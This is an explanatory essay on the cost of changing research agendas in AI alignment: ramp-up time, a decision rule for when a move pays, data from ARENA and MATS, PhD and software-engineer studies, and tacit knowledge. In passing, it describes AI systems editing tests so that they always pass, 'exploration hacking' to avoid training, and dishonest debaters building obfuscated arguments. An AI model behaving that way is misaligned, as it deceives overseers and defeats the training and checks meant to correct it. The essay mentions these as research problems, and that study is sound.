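# The cost of changing research agendas in AI alignment: ramp-up time, lost assets and how to estimate them

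## What it means to change a research agenda, and how the cost is counted

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Its researchers work in several dozen separate programmes, called research agendas, and sometimes leave one for another because the old one has stalled, the new one looks more urgent, or an employer has changed course. A researcher who changes agenda spends time learning what the specialists there already know, gives up software written for the old work, and can no longer use intuitions that may have taken years to develop. The researcher may also bring something the specialists lack. To estimate the lost time and assets in advance, one first has to settle what counts as an agenda and what counts as leaving it.

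### What an alignment agenda is

Definitions of alignment vary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, starts from a common one, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. But scientists do not know whether today's systems have coherent goals or values, so much current work aims only at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Even that is hard, because modern AI systems learn their abilities through a training process that developers design, and developers can release a system without understanding how it works inside.

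A research agenda is a programme of work with its own problem, methods and standard of progress, which people pursue over several projects. There is no official register of agendas. The closest thing is an annual survey of the field, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, whose *Methodology* groups work that shares methods, aims, or a set of leaders and collaborators. Its compilers identified about 70 agendas for 2025. Some are tightly organised, such as the "circuits" work at the AI company Anthropic, while others are huge and have no leader. The compilers split and merged many agendas and let one person or paper sit under several, so the boundaries are partly a matter of judgement.

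Three of these agendas differ about as much as research programmes in one field can.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, the web of simple numerical units that makes up nearly every current AI system. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes its main approach as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. Choosing the parts is difficult because the obvious ones, single units, tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. One small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) used a method built on the Fourier transform, a way of splitting signals into waves, and researchers understood this only afterwards. An explanation counts as good if it lets someone predict or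 deliberately change what the network does. The work is experimental and relies heavily on code. Its practical value is still an open question, and the Singapore Consensus calls it unclear how much the techniques add to simpler ones.

Scalable oversight addresses a different problem. Training depends on someone scoring a system's output, and the scores become unreliable once the work is too long or too hard to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example from software engineering, where AI systems in slightly faulty training set-ups often edit the tests so that they always pass and leave the actual problem unsolved. One of the main proposals is debate, in which two powerful AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct and a human judges. This should work if true claims are, in the end, easier to argue for than false ones. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British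 government's AI Security Institute, works on a version meant to withstand "obfuscated arguments", which a dishonest debater can build easily but an honest one would need an impossibly long time to refute. Progress in this agenda means proving that honesty wins under a set of debate rules, or showing by experiment that debate works with real judges. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

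Agent foundations has almost no experiments. Its researchers think that nobody yet has a satisfactory definition of an agent (roughly, something that pursues goals using a picture of the world), and that theory has to supply one before anyone can say much in general about powerful AI. *My research agenda in agent foundations*, by Altair, an independent researcher, describes the daily work, which consists of taking cases such as a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, or biological evolution, asking which of them optimise anything, looking for a formal definition that handles them all, and proving results from it.

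One example of a result in this work is a game-theoretic theorem about two programs that can read each other's source code before they play a one-off game in which each does better by betraying the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, guarantees that such a proof exists, so they cooperate. Altair expects even incremental results in agent foundations to take years.

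### Four kinds of move

Researchers usually stay within the same agenda when they move from one project to the next. A debate theorist who moves from studying obfuscated arguments to studying systematic errors by human judges is still working on the same problem, with the same methods, and can consult the same people. UK AISI lists both topics in one programme.

A researcher can also carry familiar methods to a new problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes an agenda of this sort. Its researchers apply light interpretability tools, such as probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in a network's internal activity) and steering (pushing that activity in a chosen direction), to concrete safety problems such as detecting hidden goals, rather than trying to reverse-engineer the whole network. Someone who arrives from reverse engineering, as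 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers did, still works on the insides of networks and knows the software, but their work is now judged by whether the tool measurably helps with the safety problem.

A researcher can also keep the same problem and change methods. Proofs about debate describe the best possible play, so they are useful only if training brings a system to that level. A system could prevent this by "exploration hacking", which means avoiding during training the very behaviour that training would reinforce. UK AISI names two ways to address this. One is to look inside the system using mechanistic interpretability, and the other is to prove something about the training process using learning theory, the mathematics of when training succeeds. The team has doubts about both, since interpretability may not scale to advanced models, and the standard theorems of learning theory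 cover only "convex" problems, which are far simpler than those neural networks pose. A researcher who switches from interpretability to learning theory would still be studying exploration hacking, but would have to replace nearly everything they use to study it.

The biggest move changes both the problem and the methods. An interpretability researcher who goes into agent foundations stops running experiments on neural networks and starts writing definitions, and has to learn what counts as a good definition among people who have argued about them for years.

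There is no sharp line between these moves, and counting them does not show how much someone's research has changed. *Become a better you* (2021) used the publication records of over 14,000 physicists to measure the change in each one's research direction, and found it uncorrelated with how readily they switched between topics. Physics is a much larger and older field than alignment, so the numbers may not carry over. But the two quantities are easy to confuse, and anyone who cites a finding about "scientists who changed direction" needs to check which one the study measured.

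### What a move takes away, and what it may add

Four things change when a researcher moves.

A researcher who changes agendas needs time to learn the new one. They first have to reach the frontier, the point at which specialists would count their work as new, and then the established rate, which is the monthly output of someone already experienced in the agenda. Ramp-up time is the total time from starting to reaching the established rate.

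Tools stay behind: code, datasets, and experimental set-ups that suit the old work and not the new.

Researchers who change agendas also lose the use of much of their tacit judgement, the skill at choosing problems and reading results that they cannot fully put into words. An interpretability researcher may see at a glance that a probe has picked up a quirk of the data instead of the intended concept, but that skill is of little use in writing a proof about debate.

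Some of these costs are offset by the outsider benefit, the value that newcomers add because they come from another field. UK AISI is counting on this benefit when it looks for complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists who do not yet work on alignment.

How much of each could be lost depends on the kind of move. The entries below are expectations based on the definitions, not measurements of alignment researchers.

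| Move | Time to learn | Tools | Judgement | Outsider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New project, same agenda | Little | Nearly all still useful | Still useful | None, since the mover is no outsider |
| New problem, same methods | The problem and its literature | Most still useful | Reading results carries over; choosing problems may not | Methods that people on the new problem may lack |
| New methods, same problem | The methods, perhaps from the ground up | Most left behind | A sense of what would solve the problem carries over; reading results does not | Close knowledge of the problem |
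| Both new | Problem and methods | Nearly all left behind | Little carries over | Possibly large, and hard to predict |

### When a move pays

The items in the table come in different units, and a decision needs one. A convenient unit is a month of work at the established rate in the old agenda. A researcher who stays for a given number of months produces that many units. A researcher who moves loses some months to learning and some to rebuilding tools, and works for the rest of the period at a different rate. The move pays when

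r × (H − L − B) > H

- H is the planning horizon in months, the period over which the results of the move count. It might be the length of a grant, or the time someone thinks is left before the problem solves itself or becomes hopeless.
- r is the established rate in the new agenda divided by the established rate in the old one, with both valued for the goal. A theorem and a piece of monitoring software have no common measure of quantity, so r has to compare what they are worth, in this case to alignment.
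- L is the number of months of output lost while learning.
- B is the number of months spent rebuilding tools.

L is shorter than the ramp-up time because people produce something while they learn. If output rose linearly from zero to the established rate, L would be half the ramp-up time. If output stayed near zero for most of the period and then jumped, L would be close to the full ramp-up time. Newcomers often learn the field by rebuilding a tool, and a month that serves both purposes belongs in either L or B, not both.

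The formula has no separate terms for judgement and outsider benefit. Judgement built up in the old agenda raises the old established rate, so the H on the right-hand side already includes its value. The time it takes to develop new judgement is part of L. Outsider benefit is part of r, which is higher for a newcomer whose background will eventually let them do more than a typical specialist.

Rearranging the inequality makes the trade easier to see:

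(r − 1) × H > r × (L + B)

The left side is the gain someone would make if they could become fully established in the new agenda overnight. The right side is the switching cost, the value lost by moving, compared with already being established in the new agenda. If r is 1 or less, no horizon is long enough to justify moving. If r is above 1, the horizon has to exceed r × (L + B) / (r − 1) months. That is twice the lost months (L + B) for an agenda twice as valuable as the old one, and eleven times for an agenda a tenth more valuable. A small improvement, even a real one, therefore rarely justifies a large move.

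Most of the disagreement about whether to move will be about r. *Agent Foundations*, a topic page on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, reports that some people believe the field must clear up its basic confusions about agents before it can achieve alignment, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. The first group would put r for a move into agent foundations far above 1. The second might put it below 1, and then L and B no longer matter. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus agreed on a list of research priorities but did not all agree on how to rank them.

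The rule is only as good as its simplifying assumptions. The most important is that the old agenda yields one unit a month until the horizon ends. Real agendas can stop producing results or suddenly pay off. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists inactive agendas in a section called "Graveyard". Changes outside an agenda can also reduce its value. For example, proponents of an entry under *Theory* in the same review argue that probes and steering will not transfer if later AI systems run on a different computational basis from today's. When the old agenda is declining, H overstates what staying would yield, so the rule makes moving look worse than it is. Replacing the H on the right-hand side with a guess at the old agenda's actual total output corrects for this. For an agenda close to a breakthrough, the same correction favours staying.

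The rule also counts a result in the last month as much as one in the first, although a mover's results all come late. If early results are worth more, because other people can build on them or because the danger is near, the rule makes moving look better than it is. It also ignores the position a mover has reached by the end of the horizon and the option of going back, and both omissions bias it against moving. A researcher who can return to the old agenda after three bad months risks less than the rule implies, provided that the old code still runs and someone still remembers the problem.

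### Switching cost and sunk cost

A sunk cost is what someone has already spent and cannot recover, whether they change agendas or stay. It should not affect the decision, but this familiar advice is harder to apply than it sounds.

Suppose an interpretability researcher has spent a year writing a codebase that records a language model's internal activity and splits it into parts, and debate now looks like a more promising agenda. The year is a sunk cost, gone whether the researcher switches or stays, so it is no reason to stay. But if the code would have made each experiment over the next two years quicker, the loss of that help counts as a cost of switching.

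One way to separate the loss from regret over past work is to imagine that a colleague wrote the code and gave it to the researcher yesterday. The researcher would not have spent a year on it, but would lose exactly as much by leaving it behind. The size of the loss therefore has little to do with how long the code took to write. A tool that took a year to build is worth almost nothing to keep if a better one has just been released for free, while a script written in an afternoon may be worth a good deal if every experiment depends on it.

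The right-hand side of the rule already includes the code's future yield, because the old established rate is that of a researcher who has the code, added up over the whole horizon H. Entering the yield as a separate loss would count it twice. B covers the tools that the new agenda needs and the researcher does not yet have. For a move into debate, that might mean software to run debates and collect human judgements. Any part of the old codebase that also works for the new agenda makes B smaller.

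### Cost to the researcher, the team and the field

If a colleague takes over the codebase, the researcher who left loses the use of it, but the team does not. The same move can therefore have a different cost for each, and the rule's answer depends on whose H, r, L and B are used.

For the researcher, L is the months when they work more slowly, and H may be as short as their contract. Altair, who has no advisor or teammates, drops a line of work once it no longer seems valuable. This doesn't disrupt anyone else's work, but nobody is there to finish what Altair started.

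When a researcher moves to another team to change agendas, both teams have losses that the researcher never sees. Established members of the new team take time from their own work to teach the newcomer. The old team loses a member, who may be the only one who understands a tool. When a whole team changes agendas, its members can divide up the learning, but no one is left to maintain the old code, so the team loses all the results it would have produced at once.

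For the field, the overall distribution of effort matters. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), which studies scientists in general rather than alignment researchers, treats changes in this distribution as a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from where they are to where they are wanted at the least total cost. Some research areas must shrink while others grow, and each possible transfer between two areas has a cost. The paper estimates which shifts of attention took place, then infers the costs that would make those shifts the least costly available. This works only to the extent that scientists did move in the least costly way. If fashion or funding drove some of the shifts, the inferred costs will reflect those too.

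The paper's basic model also assumes that everyone in an area is equally able to move. A footnote notes that in practice some people can move more easily than others, so the cost rises faster and faster as more people have to move, including those less able to switch. This matters when estimating L for a large shift, because the people who have already changed agenda are probably the ones who found it easiest, and their experience will make the next fifty moves look less costly than they will be.

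Some alignment agendas are small enough that a few departures matter. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, so five departures would remove between a twelfth and a sixth of them. It estimates over 500 for "iterative alignment", the mainstream work of correcting a model's outputs through further training, where five departures would be under 1%. These figures are rough, as the survey's authors spent about two hours on each entry. The value of a move also depends on who else is moving. UK AISI observes that the most useful research depends on what others are doing, so r for any one researcher is partly a guess about everyone else.

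The field can also reduce the cost of switching. UK AISI breaks alignment proposals into separate subproblems, many of which a specialist from an existing discipline can understand without knowing the whole debate programme. A complexity theorist who takes one on has much less to learn before doing useful work, so L is smaller. Someone at the institute had to spend time stating the problem clearly, but only once for everyone who works on it later.

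## How long it takes to reach the frontier of a new subfield

The rule for when a move is worthwhile needs a value for L, the months of output lost while learning. There seems to be no published record of how long established alignment researchers took to settle into a new agenda. Estimates therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from alignment training programmes, which mostly take people new to the field, and from studies of PhD students, software engineers and inventors.

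### Four stages that a colleague could check

Ramp-up has stages that other people can observe. First, newcomers can follow the papers, meaning they can read a new one, explain it and raise the obvious objection before a specialist does. Next, they can reproduce a result, either by getting a published number from their own code or, in a theoretical agenda, by rebuilding a proof without looking at it. They reach the frontier when they produce their first new result. Finally, they can choose good problems unaided, so their projects prove worthwhile about as often as those of researchers established in the agenda. Until then they may be productive, but only with some of a colleague's time and judgement.

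The stages come in roughly this order because some skills get feedback faster than others. Researchers reproducing a result can often check their code against the published number the same day. A poor choice of problem may take months to recognize, and even then it is hard to tell from a good problem badly handled. Someone whose projects last three months sees the results of four choices a year. Watching colleagues' projects adds a few more, which is one reason to learn in a group.

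"Time to first paper" is the easiest figure to collect, but it measures only the time to a first new result. A newcomer can produce one with a mentor choosing the problem and guiding the work, and still not know what to work on next. The figure also includes time spent on writing and review, when the newcomer may already have finished learning.

Treating the first paper as the end of ramp-up can change the decision to switch agendas. Suppose a researcher publishes after 6 months but reaches the established rate only after 18, with output rising steadily from zero. The output lost to ramp-up, L, is then equal to 9 months of work at the established rate, but counting only up to the first paper gives 3. If the new agenda is worth twice the old one and there are no tools to rebuild, switching is better than staying only over a horizon of more than 18 months. The mistaken estimate puts that threshold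 at 6 months.

### What the alignment training programmes record

The best figures for the early stages come from ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches the engineering skills used in AI safety. Participants spend one week each on the basics of neural networks (optional), interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), then a final week on a project. Much of the work is rebuilding known results. At the end of each run, the organisers ask participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone.

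| Run | Applications | Participants | Estimated weeks to learn it alone | Self-rated skill in interpretability, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 10.8 | 3.7 before, 6.1 after |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 9.4 | 3.7 before, 7.0 after |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 9.6 | 3.7 before, 6.4 after |

A well-prepared person working alone might need about ten weeks to follow the papers and reproduce results in several areas. Someone who already works on language models would need less. Participants in the January 2026 run estimated that the interpretability week was equivalent to 3.2 weeks of solo study, which may be the closest available figure for an alignment researcher who moves into interpretability from elsewhere in machine learning.

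These are guesses by people who did not study alone. The self-ratings also understate the gain, as ARENA acknowledges, because people who learn a subject discover how little they knew and that their first rating was too high. The course's main benefit may be structure and motivation rather than speed. One participant in the summer of 2026 thought they could have learned the material nearly as fast alone, but valued the course because "it provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". A researcher who changes agenda while still finishing old projects doesn't have that structure or motivation.

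The course is also selective. Applicants sit a coding test and an interview, and the organisers look for people already engaged with AI safety. The summer 2026 run took 26 people from 571 applications. Twelve of them held or were studying for a doctorate, and eight were already in AI safety jobs or fellowships. By the end, six had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had received their offers before the course began. The ten-week figure therefore applies to quick learners who had already started on AI safety.

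The main source on how long newcomers take to produce a first new result is MATS, a fellowship that places them with experienced alignment researchers. The main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received. The length of the extension gives some idea of how long the organisers think a promising newcomer still benefits from mentoring, though the extension is also a way to fund good research.

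MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's data, found at least one tracked publication for 12 of 87 fellows in a cohort that had had about six months to publish, and for 26 of 42 in one that had had about two years. The cohorts are different people, so the figures don't show how one group progressed over time. The analysis also counts anyone who took part more than once only in their latest cohort, which probably removes some of the most productive fellows from the earlier one. Even so, the gap suggests that six months is too soon to judge newcomers by their publications.

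What counts as a publication also varies. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 68% of respondents had published alignment work during or since the programme, most commonly as a LessWrong post. The 72 respondents were 46% of those who had taken part in the programme, and people with something to report are usually more likely to answer such a survey. MATS also reports on its website that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, but this figure doesn't show how quickly they became good at the work.

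MATS is about as selective as ARENA, and it selects partly on how close an applicant's experience is to the research they apply to do. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, and MATS made about 120 offers. In the track for experimental work, MATS multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it came from an adjacent area and 0.60 if it came from a distant one, so a distant applicant needed a 10 to match a direct applicant's 6. Those who get through have either closely related experience or an unusually strong record, and someone moving from a distant area can expect to take longer than they did.

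Mentors choose many of the problems, so a fellow's first paper is weak evidence that the fellow could have chosen its problem. The usual signs of ability don't predict much either. Over three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into the programme but were almost unrelated to how mentors later rated their work. This may be partly because everyone admitted could already program well. But it also fits the idea that fluent coding helps people reproduce a result quickly and helps them much less after that.

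Practitioners' advice to newcomers in interpretability suggests similar timescales. It can allow as little as a month of full-time work for the basics, then two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting a few days each, and then longer projects, with a decision every week or two about whether to drop them. The advice leaves judgement about problems until last because it takes longest to acquire and newcomers can rely on a mentor's judgement in the meantime. People with a research background in another field may go faster, but should expect to relearn some of their instincts.

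All of these figures come from experimental work on neural networks, where a newcomer can run an experiment on the first day. They are a poor guide to ramp-up time in the theory of debate or in agent foundations, where Altair expects even incremental results to take years.

### PhD students who change discipline

Larger and better data exist for people who change discipline at the start of a research career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the subject of the applicant's latest degree differed from that of the programme.

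The study measured the distance between two subjects by comparing the frequencies of the 20,000 most common words in each subject's abstracts. A formula called the Jensen–Shannon divergence converted the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A move from physics to astronomy scores 0.32, and one from psychology to neuroscience scores 0.64. The mean among applicants who changed subject was 0.305, which the study treats as the average pivot.

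Among students who enrolled, the average pivot was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, which is the share of students not yet graduated who graduate in the next short interval. For example, if 20 of every 100 remaining students who kept to their subject graduate in a particular year, about 18 of every 100 comparable students who changed subject do. If the hazard stayed constant, the average time to graduation would be about 12% longer, but the hazard changes over the course of a degree. A single hazard figure also does not separate students who finish late from students who never finish.

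The result is also less precise than the size of the dataset suggests. It comes from the 4,862 enrolled students with complete records, each compared with others in the same programme and year, adjusting for grades, test scores and several other traits. The margin of error runs from about a 1% lower hazard to about a 19% lower one.

Xiang and colleagues found no difference in how many papers the two groups published after enrolling or how often other researchers cited them. Students who had changed subject were also no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort on either measure. Changing subject may slow students early on, with most catching up later. Or PhD supervisors may supply the problems, which would hide any weakness in choosing them. The researchers also matched students to publication records by name and counted the 28% they could not find as having published nothing, which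 could hide a modest difference.

The study may understate or overstate the cost of changing subject. The university admitted only some of the people who wanted to change, and if it picked those most likely to cope, the cost for a typical applicant would be higher than the study shows. But people who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave a programme early, in which case the change itself is not what slows them down. The study does not claim to show cause and effect.

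With grades and background held equal, the average change of subject also lowered an applicant's chance of an offer by 0.80 percentage points, from a base of 15.0%. Having a recommender who published in the target field seemed to shrink this penalty by 74%, though the reduction was statistically significant on the study's two alternative measures of distance but not on its main one. These results reflect admissions committees' judgments and don't directly measure learning speed. But a student with such a letter has probably already done some work in the new field, and so began ramping up before applying. An alignment researcher can do the same by working with someone in the new agenda before leaving the old one.

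The 10.7% figure does not apply directly to a move between alignment agendas, because the study's units are whole disciplines. Moving from computer hardware to the theory of computing scores only 0.07, and moving from interpretability to experiments on debate might score zero. The figure is more relevant to the complexity theorists and cognitive scientists whom UK AISI hopes to recruit.

### How long software engineers take

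A software engineer who joins an unfamiliar project faces much the same problem as a researcher who inherits a new agenda's code. Sim and Holt (1998), in *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects*, interviewed four newcomers at one company. Mentoring worked but was inefficient, because it took up the time of people who already knew the system. Four interviews cannot establish how long ramp-up takes, but they do show where some of the time goes, including mentors' time, which is not counted in the newcomer's own L.

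Zhou and Mockus (2010), in *Developer Fluency*, measured how long new developers take to ramp up. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a new developer completed per month levelled off within a few months. In a large project, this took up to twelve months. After adjusting for task difficulty, however, they found that productivity kept rising throughout the three years they measured.

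Counting the papers someone writes on a research agenda is roughly like counting the tasks they complete on a software project. Either count can level off while the person is still getting better at harder work, so an estimate of ramp-up time based on counts will be too short. The size of this error is unknown for research, because the difficulty of a research problem is much harder to score than that of a software task.

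### The burden of knowledge, and a frontier that moves

The economist Benjamin Jones made the best-known argument that reaching the frontier is getting slower. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly, and those who specialize need larger teams to cover the same ground.

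Jones tested this on records of American inventors. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by a little over half a year per decade. They also became less likely to patent across different areas, and their teams grew. Across fields at the same point in time, specialisation and teamwork were greater where there was more prior knowledge to build on, but age at first invention hardly varied. Inventors in those fields seem to have coped by learning a smaller part of what was known.

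This evidence comes from patents rather than alignment research, and the trend could have other causes. Longer schooling may partly reflect employers' demand for credentials, and larger teams may partly reflect expensive equipment. Such causes are less likely to explain the differences between fields, because general trends in schooling or hiring would affect shallow and deep fields alike.

By this argument, a young subfield should be quick to enter. Alignment agendas have short reading lists, and learning the core techniques of several areas in ten weeks is very fast by the standards of older sciences. Three things complicate this conclusion.

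A new subfield's own work is recent, but it builds on an older discipline. Interpretability builds on machine learning, and the proofs about programs that cooperate build on mathematical logic. The same agenda can therefore take weeks for someone who already knows the underlying discipline and years for someone who has to learn it.

Knowledge in a young subfield is also badly organised. It is spread across forum posts, unfinished code and conversations, and much of what a reader finds is out of date. The participants who thought ARENA had saved them half the time or more were partly counting the time saved by having someone else sort the material.

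The frontier also moves while the newcomer is learning. Between its winter and summer runs of 2026, ARENA added a chapter on alignment science, teaching on AI control (ways to limit the harm a system could do even if its goals were bad) and new interpretability material. The interpretability material included attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how parts of a network contribute to an output. Participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the material alone barely changed. This suggests that some new material replaces old, although a course of fixed length would hide any growth in the total amount to learn.

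A simple model shows why movement matters. Suppose that reaching today's frontier would take D months of full-time learning, and that every month the field adds m months' worth of material that a newcomer needs, after subtracting what has become obsolete. A full-time learner gains 1 − m months on the frontier each month and reaches it after

D / (1 − m) months.

As an illustration, suppose a young subfield has a backlog of 6 months of full-time study (D = 6) and adds 0.25 months' worth each month (m = 0.25), while an old one has D = 36 and m = 0.02. A full-time learner reaches the frontier in 8 months in the young subfield and about 37 in the old one. A learner who can spare only half their time closes the gap at a rate of 0.5 − m, so the old subfield takes about 75 months, roughly twice as long, and the young one takes 24, three times as long. If m reaches 0.5, the half-time learner never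 reaches the frontier.

The model treats all new material as equally necessary, which overstates the problem for anyone willing to specialise, as the inventors Jones studied appear to have done. A newcomer who aims at one narrow question has a smaller D and a smaller m, but gives up breadth that they may need to judge which question is worth asking.

### Learning with AI assistants

All the figures above for software engineers and inventors, and most of those for PhDs, predate capable AI assistants. Whether an assistant shortens ramp-up depends on the stage. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested students and programmers, but none tested alignment researchers.

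Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, taught 194 physics students at Harvard two topics. Each student learned one from an AI tutor at home and the other in a class built around group problem-solving. Based on tests before and after, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and they typically spent less time. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, the tutor had worked solutions and instructions to guide students one step at a time.

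The design of an AI tool seems to matter a great deal for learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students to practise mathematics with a plain chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hinting version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI.

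The experiment that most resembles a change of research agenda is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Shen and Tamkin. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete short tasks with a Python library that none of them knew, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz about the library afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

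Participants who handed the coding over to the assistant generally scored below 40%, while those who asked for explanations or questioned its code scored 65% or more. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the higher scores may partly reflect better programmers.

These studies used assistants far weaker than those of late 2026 and tested learners within hours or weeks, whereas ramp-up takes months. A stronger assistant can explain more, but it also leaves the learner with less to do. The effect on researchers entering a new agenda will probably be uneven. AI agents can now write much of the code, so reproducing a result and perhaps getting a first new one should take less time. Nobody has shown a similar gain in the ability to choose problems, which depends on understanding why earlier results came out as they did. If that ability lags, time to first paper will fall more than ramp-up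 time, and newcomers' publication records will become a worse guide to their progress.

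## What is left behind: tools, code and judgement

Ramp-up time determines L in the rule for when a move is worthwhile. B, the other lost months, is time spent rebuilding tools, so estimating it starts with a list of what the team owns and how much of it the new agenda can use. Judgement is harder to account for because nobody can list it or hand it over. Nearly all the evidence on it comes from outside alignment: physicists copying a laser, German universities in the 1930s, and wartime shipyards. The main exceptions are experiments from summer 2026 that gave AI agents research tasks, including one in alignment.

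### What an alignment team owns

An alignment team's assets are mostly software, data and agreements with other people. The table sorts these assets for a team that switches from interpretability to debate experiments. The entries are inferred from what each agenda needs, and nobody has measured them.

| Asset | Moves with the team | Stays useful to others | Loses its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Code that runs jobs, stores results and queries models | Code that records a network's internal activity | Scripts for the figures of one paper |
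| Datasets | Questions with known answers | Labelled examples for training probes | Data produced by a model nobody uses any more |
| Trained models | Few | Networks with a deliberately planted flaw, which serve as test cases | Tools fitted to a network that a newer one has replaced |
| Evaluation sets | Questions hard enough that a judge needs help | Tests of whether an explanation predicts behaviour | Tests that current models nearly always pass |
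| Compute | A general grant or an employer's shared machines | Machines the team bought and leaves behind | An allocation for the old project only |
| Collaborators | Teammates who also move | Colleagues who carry on with the old work | Regular contact with the old agenda's specialists |

Code in the middle column stays there only if someone maintains it. Another interpretability team might want the code that records a model's internal activity, but that code needs documentation, and it needs repairs whenever the software it depends on changes. A departing team that skips this work leaves the field with much less usable code than it seems to.

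Trained models and evaluation sets lose value whether or not the team changes agenda. Many interpretability tools work on only one network, such as the sparse autoencoders (networks that split another network's activity into separate parts) that Google DeepMind trained before it cut back that work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that safety benchmarks need fresh curation for each model, because the tasks get easier as models become more capable. A team that leaves behind an asset that would have expired in six months loses at most six months of its use.

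How much compute researchers lose when they change agendas depends almost entirely on where they work and who funds their compute. A team inside a large company may keep all of it. An independent researcher whose cloud grant is tied to a particular project loses the grant when the project ends, and may wait months for another.

Most inventories of what a team leaves behind omit its record of what failed. Teams usually publish the experiments that worked, so their knowledge of which promising ideas failed, and why, stays in notebooks and memories. This knowledge is of little use to the team in its new agenda but very useful to anyone who stays in the old one. Writing it up takes a few days and is perhaps the easiest way to reduce what the field loses when a team changes agendas.

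### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge", and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand without being able to say how. In his earlier *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he describes how cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on their speed and angle of lean. Physicists can state this rule, but hardly any cyclists know it, and learning it does not teach anyone to ride.

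Polanyi thought that science depends on skills of this kind and that people learn them by example, as an apprentice learns from a master. If he was right, a researcher can't acquire them from papers alone.

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, tests this by examining how British laboratories tried to copy a new laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the TEA laser, a fairly cheap and simple gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, in 1970. Collins interviewed the scientists and found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had a working laser. Contact with a go-between who had read about the laser but never built one was not enough, and even long contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

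Part of the trouble was that the builders did not know which details mattered. The wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode had to be short, but some early builders had made it short without realising this was important, so they could not have reported it in a paper. A visitor might still learn this detail by copying the layout, without either person noticing. Collins later described a similar case in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). A Moscow group had measured how long sapphire crystals go on vibrating after a knock, and Western groups failed for about twenty years to match its results, until scientists from Moscow and Glasgow spent time in each other's laboratories.

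Other factors could explain part of the laser result. Some scientists were competing and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more, so visits may have helped because it is harder to keep secrets from someone standing next to the machine. The sample was also small, and the laboratories with good contacts may have been better ones. None of this explains why physicists who already owned a working laser could have difficulty building a second.

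Software removes one of these obstacles, because a copy of a program is exact, including the details its author never thought about. An alignment researcher can download a colleague's code and get the colleague's result. But a researcher who then changes, say, the model, the data or the question needs to know which of the program's hundred settings matter, and the code alone doesn't supply that knowledge. Collins has since distinguished knowledge that people have not yet put into words from knowledge that they can acquire only through bodily practice or life in a community. Much of what alignment researchers know about their settings is probably of the first kind, and a team can write some of it down before it leaves.

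### What judgement consists of in alignment work

One part of judgement is telling a bug from a finding. Suppose a probe meant to detect lying reaches 99% accuracy. It may have found a real signal of lying, or it may be measuring length because the lies in the dataset are shorter than the true statements. An experienced interpretability researcher would be suspicious of such high accuracy, and might train the same probe on shuffled labels, test it on lies from another source, or check whether a word count does equally well. Each check is easy to describe, but it takes skill to know which of many possible checks to run first.

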